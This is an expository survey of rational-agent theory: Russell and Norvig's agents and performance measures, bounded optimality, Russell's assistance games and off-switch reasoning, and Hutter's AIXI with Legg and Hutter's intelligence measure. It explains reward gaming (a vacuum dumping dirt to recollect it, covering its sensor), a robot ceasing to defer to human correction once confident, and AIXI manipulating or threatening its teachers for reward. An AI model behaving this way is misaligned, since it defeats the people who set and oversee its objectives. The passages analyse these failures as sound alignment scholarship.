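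Writing out even this function takes a lot of room. With |P| possible percepts and a lifetime of T steps, the table has

|P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ

entries, which for four percepts and 1,000 steps is about 10⁶⁰². The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* (2009) puts the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, against fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The *agent program* is the code that produces the behaviour on a physical machine, and for the vacuum cleaner it needs only three rules:

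- if the square is dirty, suck
- if the agent is on A, move right
- if the agent is on B, move left

A program receives one percept at a time and must store any earlier ones it needs. The three rules need no memory, but they stop working if the location sensor fails. An agent that perceives only "clean" cannot tell which way to go, and one that always moves left will push against the wall forever if it starts on A. Choosing a direction by coin flip gets it to the other square in two steps on average. It is usually better for the agent to keep an internal record of the parts of the world it can't currently see, and to update that record using a model of how the world changes and what the agent's actions do.

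More elaborate programs add a goal, such as a taxi's destination, and choose actions that the model predicts will reach it. Others add a *utility function*, which scores how desirable each outcome is, so the program can trade speed against safety. All of these programs implement an agent function, and the definition of a rational agent doesn't require any particular one.

### Clocks and calculators

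This definition is so broad that Russell and Norvig apply it to a clock, which has no percepts and does the right thing by moving its hands. If its owner takes it from California to Australia, the clock ought to reset itself, but nobody blames it for failing to, because it cannot perceive the trip. Russell and Norvig also treat a calculator's square-root function as an agent whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. In the third edition, their example is a calculator that displays "4" after somebody types "2 + 2 =", and they remark that calling it an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

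Russell and Norvig conclude that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In their view, AI differs from other engineering only in degree, because it deals with systems that have substantial computing resources and face nontrivial decisions. They take the same approach to whether a taxi's control program should treat another car as an agent or as a moving object. The program should treat the car as an agent if the car's behaviour is best described as maximising a measure that depends on what the taxi does.

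This means Russell and Norvig don't have to argue about what agency really is, a question philosophers have since taken up for reinforcement learners. But we learn almost nothing about a system by showing that it fits the definition, since a clock fits too. Any substantive account of an agent has to come from the standard used to judge its choices.

### What makes a choice rational

What is rational for an agent at a given moment depends on four things:

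1. the *performance measure*, which defines success
2. what the agent already knows about the environment
3. the actions it can take
4. its percept sequence so far

For every possible percept sequence, a rational agent chooses an action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. Rationality therefore depends on the expected outcome rather than the actual one. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling off an airliner has not acted irrationally. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even if the person's percepts contain no sign of a truck, because the risk is too high and looking first would improve his prospects. Rationality therefore includes gathering information and learning from it.

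Built-in knowledge can be a weakness. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to its nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance with it, because evolution built in the assumption that the ball would be there. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks *autonomy* to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. They don't ask for complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random.

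The vacuum cleaner shows how much the four conditions matter. Suppose the measure awards one point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, clean squares stay clean, and the agent knows the layout but not where the dirt is. If both squares are dirty, the three-rule program cleans the first on step 1, moves on step 2 and cleans the second on step 3. Counting the squares after each action, it scores 1,998 out of 2,000, and no program can do better. But it spends the remaining steps moving between two clean squares. If the measure also deducts a point for each move, the same program scores 1,000 and is no longer rational, because an agent that stops once both squares are clean scores 1,997.

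### The performance measure

In 1995, Russell and Norvig insisted on judging an agent's success by an objective measure "imposed by some authority", by which they meant outside observers. They did not rely on the agent's own opinion because some agents could not answer and others would deceive themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted a prize they failed to win. The measure was not part of the agent program, and an agent could do well without any knowledge of it, as a square-root calculator does.

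In the third edition, Russell and Norvig make the requirement more exact by stressing that a performance measure evaluates a sequence of "environment states, not agent states". If success depended on the agent's opinion of its own performance, the agent could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. A vacuum robot judged by environment states gains nothing by covering its dirt sensor, because the floor stays as dirty as before.

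A performance measure set outside the agent can still reward the wrong behavior. A footnote in the 1995 edition warns that a clever vacuum-cleaning agent, judged by the obvious measure of how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the third edition, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again.

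In a numerical example, the two-square machine has an extra action that drops one load of dirt on the square where it stands. Both squares start dirty, and the run lasts 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Loads of dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then leaves the floor alone | 2 | 1,998 |
| Cleans both squares, then alternates dumping and sucking | 500 | 1,499 |

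The dumping agent ranks far ahead on the first measure and behind on the second. Both measures are objective and concern the environment, so the rule about environment states does not prevent the dumping. Russell and Norvig recommend designing the measure around what one actually wants in the environment instead of how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto give nearly the same advice about rewards. It is not always easy to follow because, as the 1995 footnote explains, weighing dirt is simpler than determining how clean a floor is.

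Even a performance measure based on clean floors doesn't settle which behavior is better, because an agent that does a mediocre job all day can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works hard and takes long breaks. Choosing between them is a question of values, which Russell and Norvig compare to choosing between an economy where everyone is moderately poor and one where some are rich and others very poor. The performance measure has to include this choice, which the theory of rational agents doesn't determine.

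### Where reinforcement learning fits

An observer can use a performance measure to judge an agent, but the agent can use it to improve only if some information about the measure reaches the agent. The book introduces reward in this role. The third edition divides a learning agent into four parts. The *performance element*, which the earlier discussion treated as the whole agent, chooses actions. The *learning element* modifies the performance element. The *problem generator* suggests exploratory actions. The *critic* evaluates how well the agent is doing against a fixed performance standard and sends the result to the learning element.

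The critic is necessary because percepts do not indicate whether the agent is doing well. A chess program may receive a percept indicating that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard to establish that checkmate is good. The critic is part of the agent, but the standard is conceptually outside it, for the same reason that Sutton and Barto put the computation of reward outside the agent. *Intelligent Agents* says that, "in a sense", the standard "distinguishes part of the incoming percept as a reward (or penalty)". Pain and hunger are examples of hard-wired standards in animals.

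Russell and Norvig's agent receives percepts but no separate reward signal, unlike the agent in the basic version of Sutton and Barto's model. Which percepts count as good or bad is fixed in advance. This arrangement is closer to the one in Sutton and Barto's last chapter, where reward is a known function of the observation.

Under this arrangement, reward can also differ from performance. An automated taxi that shakes its passengers gets no tips, and if the standard counts lost tips as a penalty, the taxi can learn to drive more gently. But the taxi's performance measure covers safety, legality and comfort, and tips are only evidence of these. Passengers in a hurry might tip well for an illegal turn, so the reward would encourage a turn that the performance measure counts against the taxi.

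Reinforcement learning also covers only some of the environments in the book. Russell and Norvig sort these environments by several properties, which the table shows for four of their examples and for the can-collecting robot with a working battery gauge.

| Environment | Observable | Agents | Next state | Decisions | While the agent deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | Fully | One | Determined | Affect later ones | Nothing changes |
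| Poker | Partly | Several | Chancy | Affect later ones | Nothing changes |
| Part-picking robot | Partly | One | Chancy | Independent | World changes |
| Taxi driving | Partly | Several | Chancy | Affect later ones | World changes |
| Can robot | Fully | One | Chancy | Affect later ones | Nothing changes |

An environment can also be *known* or unknown to the agent or its designer. In a known environment, the outcomes of all actions, or their probabilities, are given. Solitaire is known but only partly observable, since the player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards. A new video game may be fully observable but unknown, because the player has to find out what the buttons do. Dynamic programming requires the can robot's table of probabilities, so reinforcement learning is used when that table is unknown.

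The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines agents in chapter 2, covers Markov decision processes under decision-making, and reaches reinforcement learning only in the part on machine learning, after hundreds of pages on search, logic, planning and probability. Sutton and Barto treat learning from reward as the problem a complete agent faces, while Russell and Norvig treat it as one way to build a rational agent, and a designer who knows the environment well enough may not need it.

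### Bounded optimality

The definition of rationality is hard to satisfy because computing the action with the highest expected performance takes time, and the situation may change before the agent finishes. An essay published by Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is useless if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Russell himself argued, with Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments. They examine what might replace the ideal. A *calculatively rational* program eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose the correct chess move. In the vacuum world, suppose a program spends 500 steps planning while both squares are dirty, and then cleans them without a mistake. It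 scores 998, while the three rules, which involve no planning, score 1,998.

One response is to make the agent choose its computations as carefully as its actions, so that it keeps thinking only while the expected benefit outweighs the delay. Russell and Subramanian call this *metalevel rationality*. But deciding which computations to run is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

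Their own proposal moves the choice from the agent to its designer. Let M be a machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and E the environment. A *bounded-optimal* program is

l* = the program l in L with the highest value V(l, M, E)

where V is the performance the program achieves when it runs on that machine in that environment. Time spent thinking counts against a program automatically, because the agent function records what the agent does at every step, including doing nothing while it computes. And since every candidate is a program the machine can run, the standard never demands the impossible.

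Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program has this property if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program. The property is easier to achieve, and programs that have it can serve as building blocks for larger systems.

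Bounded optimality answers the objection that perfect rationality is impossible, but it gives no general way to find the best program for a given machine and environment. Perfect rationality at least gives a rule for choosing an action in any situation, even if nobody can follow it. A boundedly optimal program may also be a collection of shortcuts that teaches us little. Russell and Subramanian accept these limits. They suggest that AI as a whole is the study of bounded optimality, but say only that this view "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

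### The standard model and its critics

A bounded-optimal vacuum cleaner with the wrong performance measure will still dump dirt, as efficiently as its hardware allows. By 2020, the problem of specifying the right objective had become Russell and Norvig's main reservation about their own framework. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the fourth edition, they use the term *standard model* for the approach of building machines that pursue objectives people supply. They doubt that this approach will prove right in the long run, because it requires people to specify the objective completely. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the same edition, they add that the performance measure may be unknown, because the designer isn't sure how to write it down or doesn't know whose preferences will matter.

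The criticism covers reinforcement learning, which Russell (2022) lists in *If We Succeed* as one version of the standard model, alongside route planners that minimise a cost. Russell calls the standard model a mistake, despite its achievements, because it applies a definition of intelligence that suits people, who pursue their own objectives, to machines that are supposed to pursue ours. The more capable the machine, the more damage an error in its objective can do, and a capable machine may also act in advance to stop anybody from interfering.

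Russell proposes a machine whose task is to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't know. The formal version is an *assistance game* between a person and a robot. Both aim to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does, asks for and forbids. The game keeps the exchange of actions and observations and a quantity to maximise, but removes the reward signal.

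Uncertainty gives such a robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose it can book an expensive hotel room for someone, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the booking is worth 50 to her and a 40% chance that it costs her 30. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18. If the robot defers to her, and she approves only a booking she wants, the bad case drops out and the expected value is 0.6 × 50 = 30. More generally, if u is the value of the action to her,

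value of deferring = E[max(u, 0)] ≥ E[u] = value of acting

The same reasoning applies to an off switch, since a person who switches the robot off is providing evidence that its plan was bad.

The main objection is that the robot has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain. Once it is sure that u is positive, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by asking. That is harmless if the robot is right. But if it started from bad assumptions or misread the evidence, it can be certain and wrong, and then it has no more reason to let itself be switched off than a machine with a fixed objective.

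Because people make mistakes, the robot may stop deferring before it is certain what the woman wants. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the robot is 90% confident that she wants the room. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 30 = 42. Deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 40.2, so the robot books the room without asking.

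Russell acknowledges part of this difficulty. An assistance-game robot is guaranteed to be no worse for people than having no robot only under certain assumptions about its initial probabilities. The robot also needs an accurate account of human error. If it sees someone lose at chess and assumes that she plays perfectly, it will conclude that she wanted to lose. A designer who can't write down what people want must therefore write down how their behaviour reveals it, and an error there can mislead the robot just as an error in the reward would. People's preferences also change, and a machine might learn to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

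Critics in AI safety also point out that an assistance game specifies what the machine should try to do but doesn't explain how to train a machine that actually tries to do it. The standard model has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer a fixed objective, but it means that uncertainty about the objective cannot be a complete solution.

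## Hutter's universal agent AIXI, 2000 to 2007

Russell and Norvig's rational agent takes the action with the highest expected performance. Calculating that expectation requires probabilities, but Russell and Norvig's definition does not supply any for an agent that knows nothing about its environment. Marcus Hutter proposed a single set of probabilities for all such cases in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He first called the resulting agent AIξ, after the Greek letter he used for these probabilities, and later AIXI.

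Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the problem that AI is trying to solve. He did not design it to be run, and nobody can run it. He points out that with unlimited computing power, a program could easily play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but driving a car would still not be trivial, because nobody has stated precisely what a perfect driver would have to do.

### Two machines and two tapes

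Hutter treats the agent and its environment as two *Turing machines*, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent runs a program p, its policy, and the environment runs a program q. In each cycle the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on a second tape for the agent to read. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so a percept can depend on past actions but not on future ones.

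Each machine also has a work tape for its calculations that the other cannot reach, so the agent and the environment can affect each other only through the agent's actions and percepts. A real robot lacks this protection because its computer is a physical object that someone can drop or unplug, and later critics made this difference one of their main objections to AIXI.

Up to this point, either of the two machines could be the agent. Hutter distinguishes them by splitting each percept into an observation o and a reward r, and by giving the agent the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. His reason is that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The environment may also learn from the agent, but does not have to.

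Under this arrangement, people control the reward only as long as the agent does not control them. Hutter acknowledges that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its teachers. He regards this as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not just AIXI. But AIXI has no reason to avoid manipulation or threats, because a reward that a teacher gives under threat is the same number on the tape as one given for good work.

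### Planning in a known environment

Suppose the agent knows the probability μ(o, r | h, a) of every percept after every history h and action a, and that it will live for m cycles. Write V(h) for the most reward it can expect to collect after history h. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σ μ(o, r | h, a) [r + V(haor)]

The sum runs over all possible percepts, haor is the history with one more action and percept added, and V is zero after cycle m. Working backwards from the last cycle gives the best action after every possible history. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and says there is nothing remarkable about it.

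The equation is Bellman's, with complete histories in place of states, so the environment doesn't need the Markov property. Hutter imagines an agent with a video camera, a lifetime of about 2³² (four billion) cycles, and around 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept. A table of values would be useless to a learner in such an environment, but AIμ doesn't need to learn because it already knows μ.

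### A prior for every computable environment

When the agent does not know μ, Hutter replaces it using a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest one. Legg and Hutter illustrate Occam's razor in *Universal Intelligence* with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth.

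The theory needs an exact measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x, which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1965, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For most long random strings, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Solomonoff's *universal prior* is based on an imaginary experiment in which fair coin flips choose each bit of a program for a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits therefore has probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a string is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with it. If the rule "add 2" takes 10 bits to write and the longer formula takes 30, the simple rule starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight, and it keeps this advantage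 as long as both fit the data. If the next number is 58, the simple rule is eliminated.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns to predict any sequence whose true probabilities a computer could calculate. Let μ be the true distribution. Add up the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit, over the entire infinite sequence. Apart from a constant, the total is at most

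½ ln 2 × K(μ)

For a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 350. An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink to zero, so the predictions must approach the true probabilities. Hutter derived a similar bound on mistakes. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, and a predictor that knows μ makes 10,000 mistakes on a noisy sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 1,800 more on average.

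The theorem assumes that μ is computable, which still allows μ to be random. A sequence of random coin flips qualifies, because a computer can calculate the probabilities even though it can't predict the flips. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe isn't computable in this sense.

The prior also depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines can add at most the length of that program to K, however long the string is. But a 100-bit translation program can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, and later work found choices of U that badly mislead the agent.

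### AIXI in one line

A predictor's guesses do not affect the sequence it is trying to predict, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees. Hutter therefore lets each program q receive the agent's actions as input, and puts the universal prior over such programs into the planning equation in place of μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in a single line. In cycle k, with the symbols in parentheses showing what each maximum or sum ranges over, AIXI takes the action

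aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The final sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program of length ℓ(q). Each additional bit halves it.
- Σ(q) adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly these percepts. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so a program that contradicts any of them contributes nothing.
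- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life, for one possible future.
- The alternating max and Σ describe a plan. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do, and each max picks the agent's best response. They follow the order of time because a later action can depend on an earlier percept.
- arg max(aₖ) picks the action that begins the best plan.

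AIXI learns only by dropping programs that are inconsistent with its history. The programs are deterministic, but together they can also represent noisy environments. For example, many programs can describe the same coin-tossing game, each with a different sequence of tosses written into it, and their combined weights act as probabilities. The designer chooses only the machine U, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime m.

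### Two environments and a risky action

In a simple example, the agent considers only two programs: a 3-bit program that describes a stingy environment and a 5-bit program that describes a generous one. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent assigns the stingy environment a probability of 0.8 and the generous one 0.2. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. A risky action always gives a reward of 1 in the generous environment and 0 in the stingy one.

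An agent that cared only about the next reward would never take the risky action, since its expected reward is 0.2. But taking it once reveals which environment the agent is in. If it pays 1, the agent can repeat it for the rest of its life. If it pays 0, the agent has lost half a point and goes back to the safe action. With n steps left, trying it now has an expected total of

0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4

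while always playing safe earns 0.5n.

| Steps left | Always safe | Try the risky action once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

The agent therefore tries the risky action whenever more than four steps remain. It does so immediately, because each step of delay reduces the expected total by 0.1. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, such as acting at random on some fraction of steps. It explores only when it calculates, as part of planning, that the information is valuable enough.

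The example also shows how strongly the prior influences the agent. If the generous program is d bits longer than the stingy one, the agent tries the risky action only when more than 2ᵈ steps remain. Here d is 2. If d were 10, the agent would need more than 1,024 steps, so with a lifetime of 1,000 steps it would never try the risky action.

### Familiar problems as reward problems

Hutter supports his claim that every AI problem fits this form by converting four kinds of problem.

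| Problem | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a sequence of bits | The predicted bit | None needed | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| A game such as chess | A move | The opponent's reply | 1, 0 or −1 at the end for a win, draw or loss |
| Minimising a function | An input to try | The function's value | Minus the value |
| Supervised learning | A label for the object shown | The next object, with its label or a question mark | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |

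Hutter shows that for AIμ, the agent that knows μ, the converted problem has the same solution as the original. For example, AIμ predicts the most probable bit and plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. The move to AIXI, which has to learn μ, is harder to justify.

Hutter could prove only a weak result for prediction, which ought to be the easiest case because Solomonoff had already solved it. For a sequence generated by a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 28 mistakes. Hutter's bound for AIXI is proportional to 2²⁰ (about a million) and covers only a version that looks one step ahead. His proof shows that each AIXI mistake eliminates at least one program, whereas each mistake by Solomonoff's method eliminates half of them. Hutter had a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that AIXI does much better than his bound.

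In a game, AIXI has to learn the rules from its rewards, so Hutter considers many games in a row. If an illegal move immediately loses, the agent should quickly learn which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose and tries to delay defeat, and eventually it wins by luck and learns what winning is. Hutter calls this discussion informal. He also suggests that AIXI could learn a weak opponent's habits and exploit them, which a player who always assumes perfect play would not do.

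Minimising a function requires exploration. In Hutter's example, a function has two possible inputs, each with a value from 1 to 4, and all 16 such functions are equally likely. The agent tries one input and gets 2. The other has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the known input forever. But the other value has a one-in-four chance of being 1. With n tries left, testing it gives an expected total of 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1), compared with 2n for repeating the known input, so a planning agent tests it if more than three tries remain. Hutter's other examples include designing a cheap car and producing paintings that a particular person likes.

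Hutter argues that AIXI can learn from a teacher's labelled examples, although it has no built-in method for doing so. If a teacher shows it many objects with their correct labels, the shortest programs that predict these observations must contain the rule that connects objects to labels, so AIXI learns the rule without any reward. It needs rewards only to learn that it should supply the label when it sees a question mark in its place, which takes very little information. Without labelled examples, AIXI would have to learn the whole rule from rewards, which often provide less than one bit per cycle.

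These conversions make the claim about form convincing, but they do not make the problems easier to solve. Hutter admits this for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns. Using AIXI to solve it would replace a very slow calculation with one that nobody can complete.

### What Hutter proved about optimality

Hutter's main claim is that AIXI is *universally optimal*, meaning that no other program can solve problems or learn in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. In his 2003 account this is Claim 9, worded "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He proved several weaker results.

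AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it experiences, but this does not guarantee good actions. Suppose the agent in the two-environment example has three steps left and is in the generous environment. It takes the safe action each time, correctly predicts a reward of 0.5, and collects 1.5 in total when it could have had 3. Its predictions about the action it never takes remain wrong because nothing it sees can correct them.

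AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter describes this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it excludes few policies. With ten steps to go, the agent that tries the risky action earns 4.5 in the stingy environment and 10 in the generous one, while the agent that always plays safe earns 5 in both. Each does better than the other in one environment, so both can be Pareto optimal.

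Hutter would have liked to prove that AIXI is *self-optimising*, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment, but no agent can achieve this. He shows why with a pair of environments he calls HeavenHell. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The two environments differ only in which action leads where, so any first action leads to hell in one of them. Hutter describes a similar real case, a robot whose battery dies before it has learned to recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to look after itself.

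Hutter could hope for only a conditional result, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves one. It concerns an agent that plans with a weighted mixture of the environments in a given class, as AIXI does with all computable environments. If any policy is self-optimising throughout the class, then so is this agent. The theorem applies to MDPs in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. It does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's class includes HeavenHell. Legg and Hutter therefore overstate the result when they write that AIXI provably converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. In his 2012 summary, Hutter attributes this property only to "a variant" of AIXI.

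These results also leave open how long learning takes. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of N possible actions is ever rewarded, and any agent may have to try N − 1 wrong ones first. With about a million actions, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one, but finding it can take a million cycles. A bound based only on the environment's complexity is therefore useless here, though such bounds are useful in prediction. On the web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter offers 100 to 500 euros for bounds on AIXI's performance over a finite time, a problem he calls one of the core open questions.

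The choice of lifetime also causes problems. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday, and that k consecutive days of work entitle it to k² days off. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. An agent with an infinite lifetime can always get a longer holiday by working another day first, so it never stops working and receives no reward. The infinite lifetime causes this problem, not the universal prior, because the same thing happens to AIμ, which is given the exact rules. Hutter discusses several ways of discounting later rewards but leaves the matter unsettled.

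### Why nobody can compute AIXI

To apply the formula exactly, a computer would have to find every program that agrees with the history so far. Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify all of them. The weights in the formula are therefore *incomputable*, no matter how fast the computer is.

A computer can still approximate them by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI's actions are *limit-computable*, which means that some algorithm produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that this is not true in general. One obstacle is ties. With exactly four steps left in the two-environment example, both actions are worth 2.0. An algorithm that can only approximate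 these values can't establish that they are equal, so it might switch between the two actions forever, even though either would be fine.

The other obstacle arises when the agent has an infinite future. Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures in which percepts keep arriving forever, and identifying those futures makes the problem even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by defining value one step at a time, as Bellman did, and by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. This version of AIXI is limit-computable even with an infinite future. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ideal that nobody can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research.

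AIXI can be approximated in the limit, but that does not make it practical to use. In his theory, Hutter deliberately counts how much data an agent needs and ignores how long it computes. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. AIXI would have no trouble with it, because a short program can recover the message by trying every possible factor. The cipher is secure in practice because a real computer would take too long to run this program.

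### AIXItl

Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only agent programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. It runs all of them and follows the best one. The hard part is deciding which is best, because the true value of a program's advice is itself incomputable. Each program therefore has to output an estimate of its future reward together with its action. To stop programs from winning with inflated estimates, Hutter admits only those with a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves. The algorithm works as follows:

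1. Before it starts acting, it checks every string up to a chosen length P to see whether it is a valid proof of this kind, and keeps the programs that pass.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets an estimate of zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

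Hutter proved that AIXItl always has an estimate at least as high as that of any program within these limits. The search for proofs takes time proportional to P² × 2ᴾ, and each cycle takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t. A length limit of 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, allows roughly 10³⁰ programs. If each ran for a microsecond, a single cycle would take about 40 million billion years. The initial search would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

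The guarantee has limits besides the computation it requires. AIXItl ignores programs that choose excellent actions but cannot justify them, and programs that do not overrate their expected reward if this cannot be proved. It can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, which Hutter compares to taking over a stranger's chess game, where even a strong player may struggle to continue the plan. He still saw it as real progress to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". Later researchers built working approximations by giving up most of this generality. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

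### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to score agents. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

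V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit keeps the sum finite and avoids the need for a discount factor. Simple environments count for more, so agents that use Occam's razor score higher.

The formula gives these scores when applied to only the stingy and generous environments, with a lifetime of ten steps and all rewards divided by ten.

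| Agent | Stingy (weight 1/8) | Generous (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Always safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Tries the risky action once | 0.45 | 1 | 0.088 |

The winner is the agent that behaves as AIXI would, and this holds in general because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise the same weighted sum. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is the most intelligent agent possible. That conclusion depends on whether Υ is a good measure of intelligence.

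Legg and Hutter test their measure of intelligence by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it would fail in almost every environment other than chess. An agent that only keeps statistics on which action was followed by the most reward ranks above both. One that remembers two steps ranks higher, because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions. An agent that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher than that. It will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, for the larger reward of sliding down, while agents that don't plan ahead mostly stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter are unsure where humans would rank, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

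This ranking agrees with common sense, but it covers only simple agents. For more complex ones, it is usually difficult to prove which scores higher. Υ is incomputable because K is. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents on randomly generated environments, but leave designing such a test to later work. They acknowledge that the scores depend on the universal machine used to measure K, and that a different machine can reverse the order of two agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but don't prove it.

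Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing time and memory out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality instead judges a program by how well it performs on a given machine, so AIXI has no score by that standard because no machine can run it.

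## One problem written in the three frameworks

Sutton and Barto, Russell and Norvig, and Hutter all describe a loop of action and perception, but in different notations. Describing one small robot in all three notations shows how much they agree.

The robot is a vacuum cleaner on two squares, A and B. It starts on A with both squares dirty and works for 100 steps. It can move left, move right, suck, wait, or cover its dirt sensor. Whenever both squares are clean, new dirt falls during the next step on the square the robot was not on when the step began. The sensor normally shows the true condition of both squares, and the reward after each step is the number of squares it shows as clean. Covering the sensor puts a permanent sticker over the lens, and the sensor then shows both squares as clean, whatever is on the floor.

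### Three notations

In Sutton and Barto's version, the designer begins by choosing the states. A state here lists the robot's square, the condition of A, the condition of B, and whether the lens is open or covered, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. For this robot, every probability in the dynamics function p is 0 or 1. Two entries for the starting state are

p((A, clean, dirty, open), 1 | (A, dirty, dirty, open), suck) = 1

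p((A, dirty, dirty, covered), 2 | (A, dirty, dirty, open), cover) = 1

A policy gives an action for each of the 16 states.

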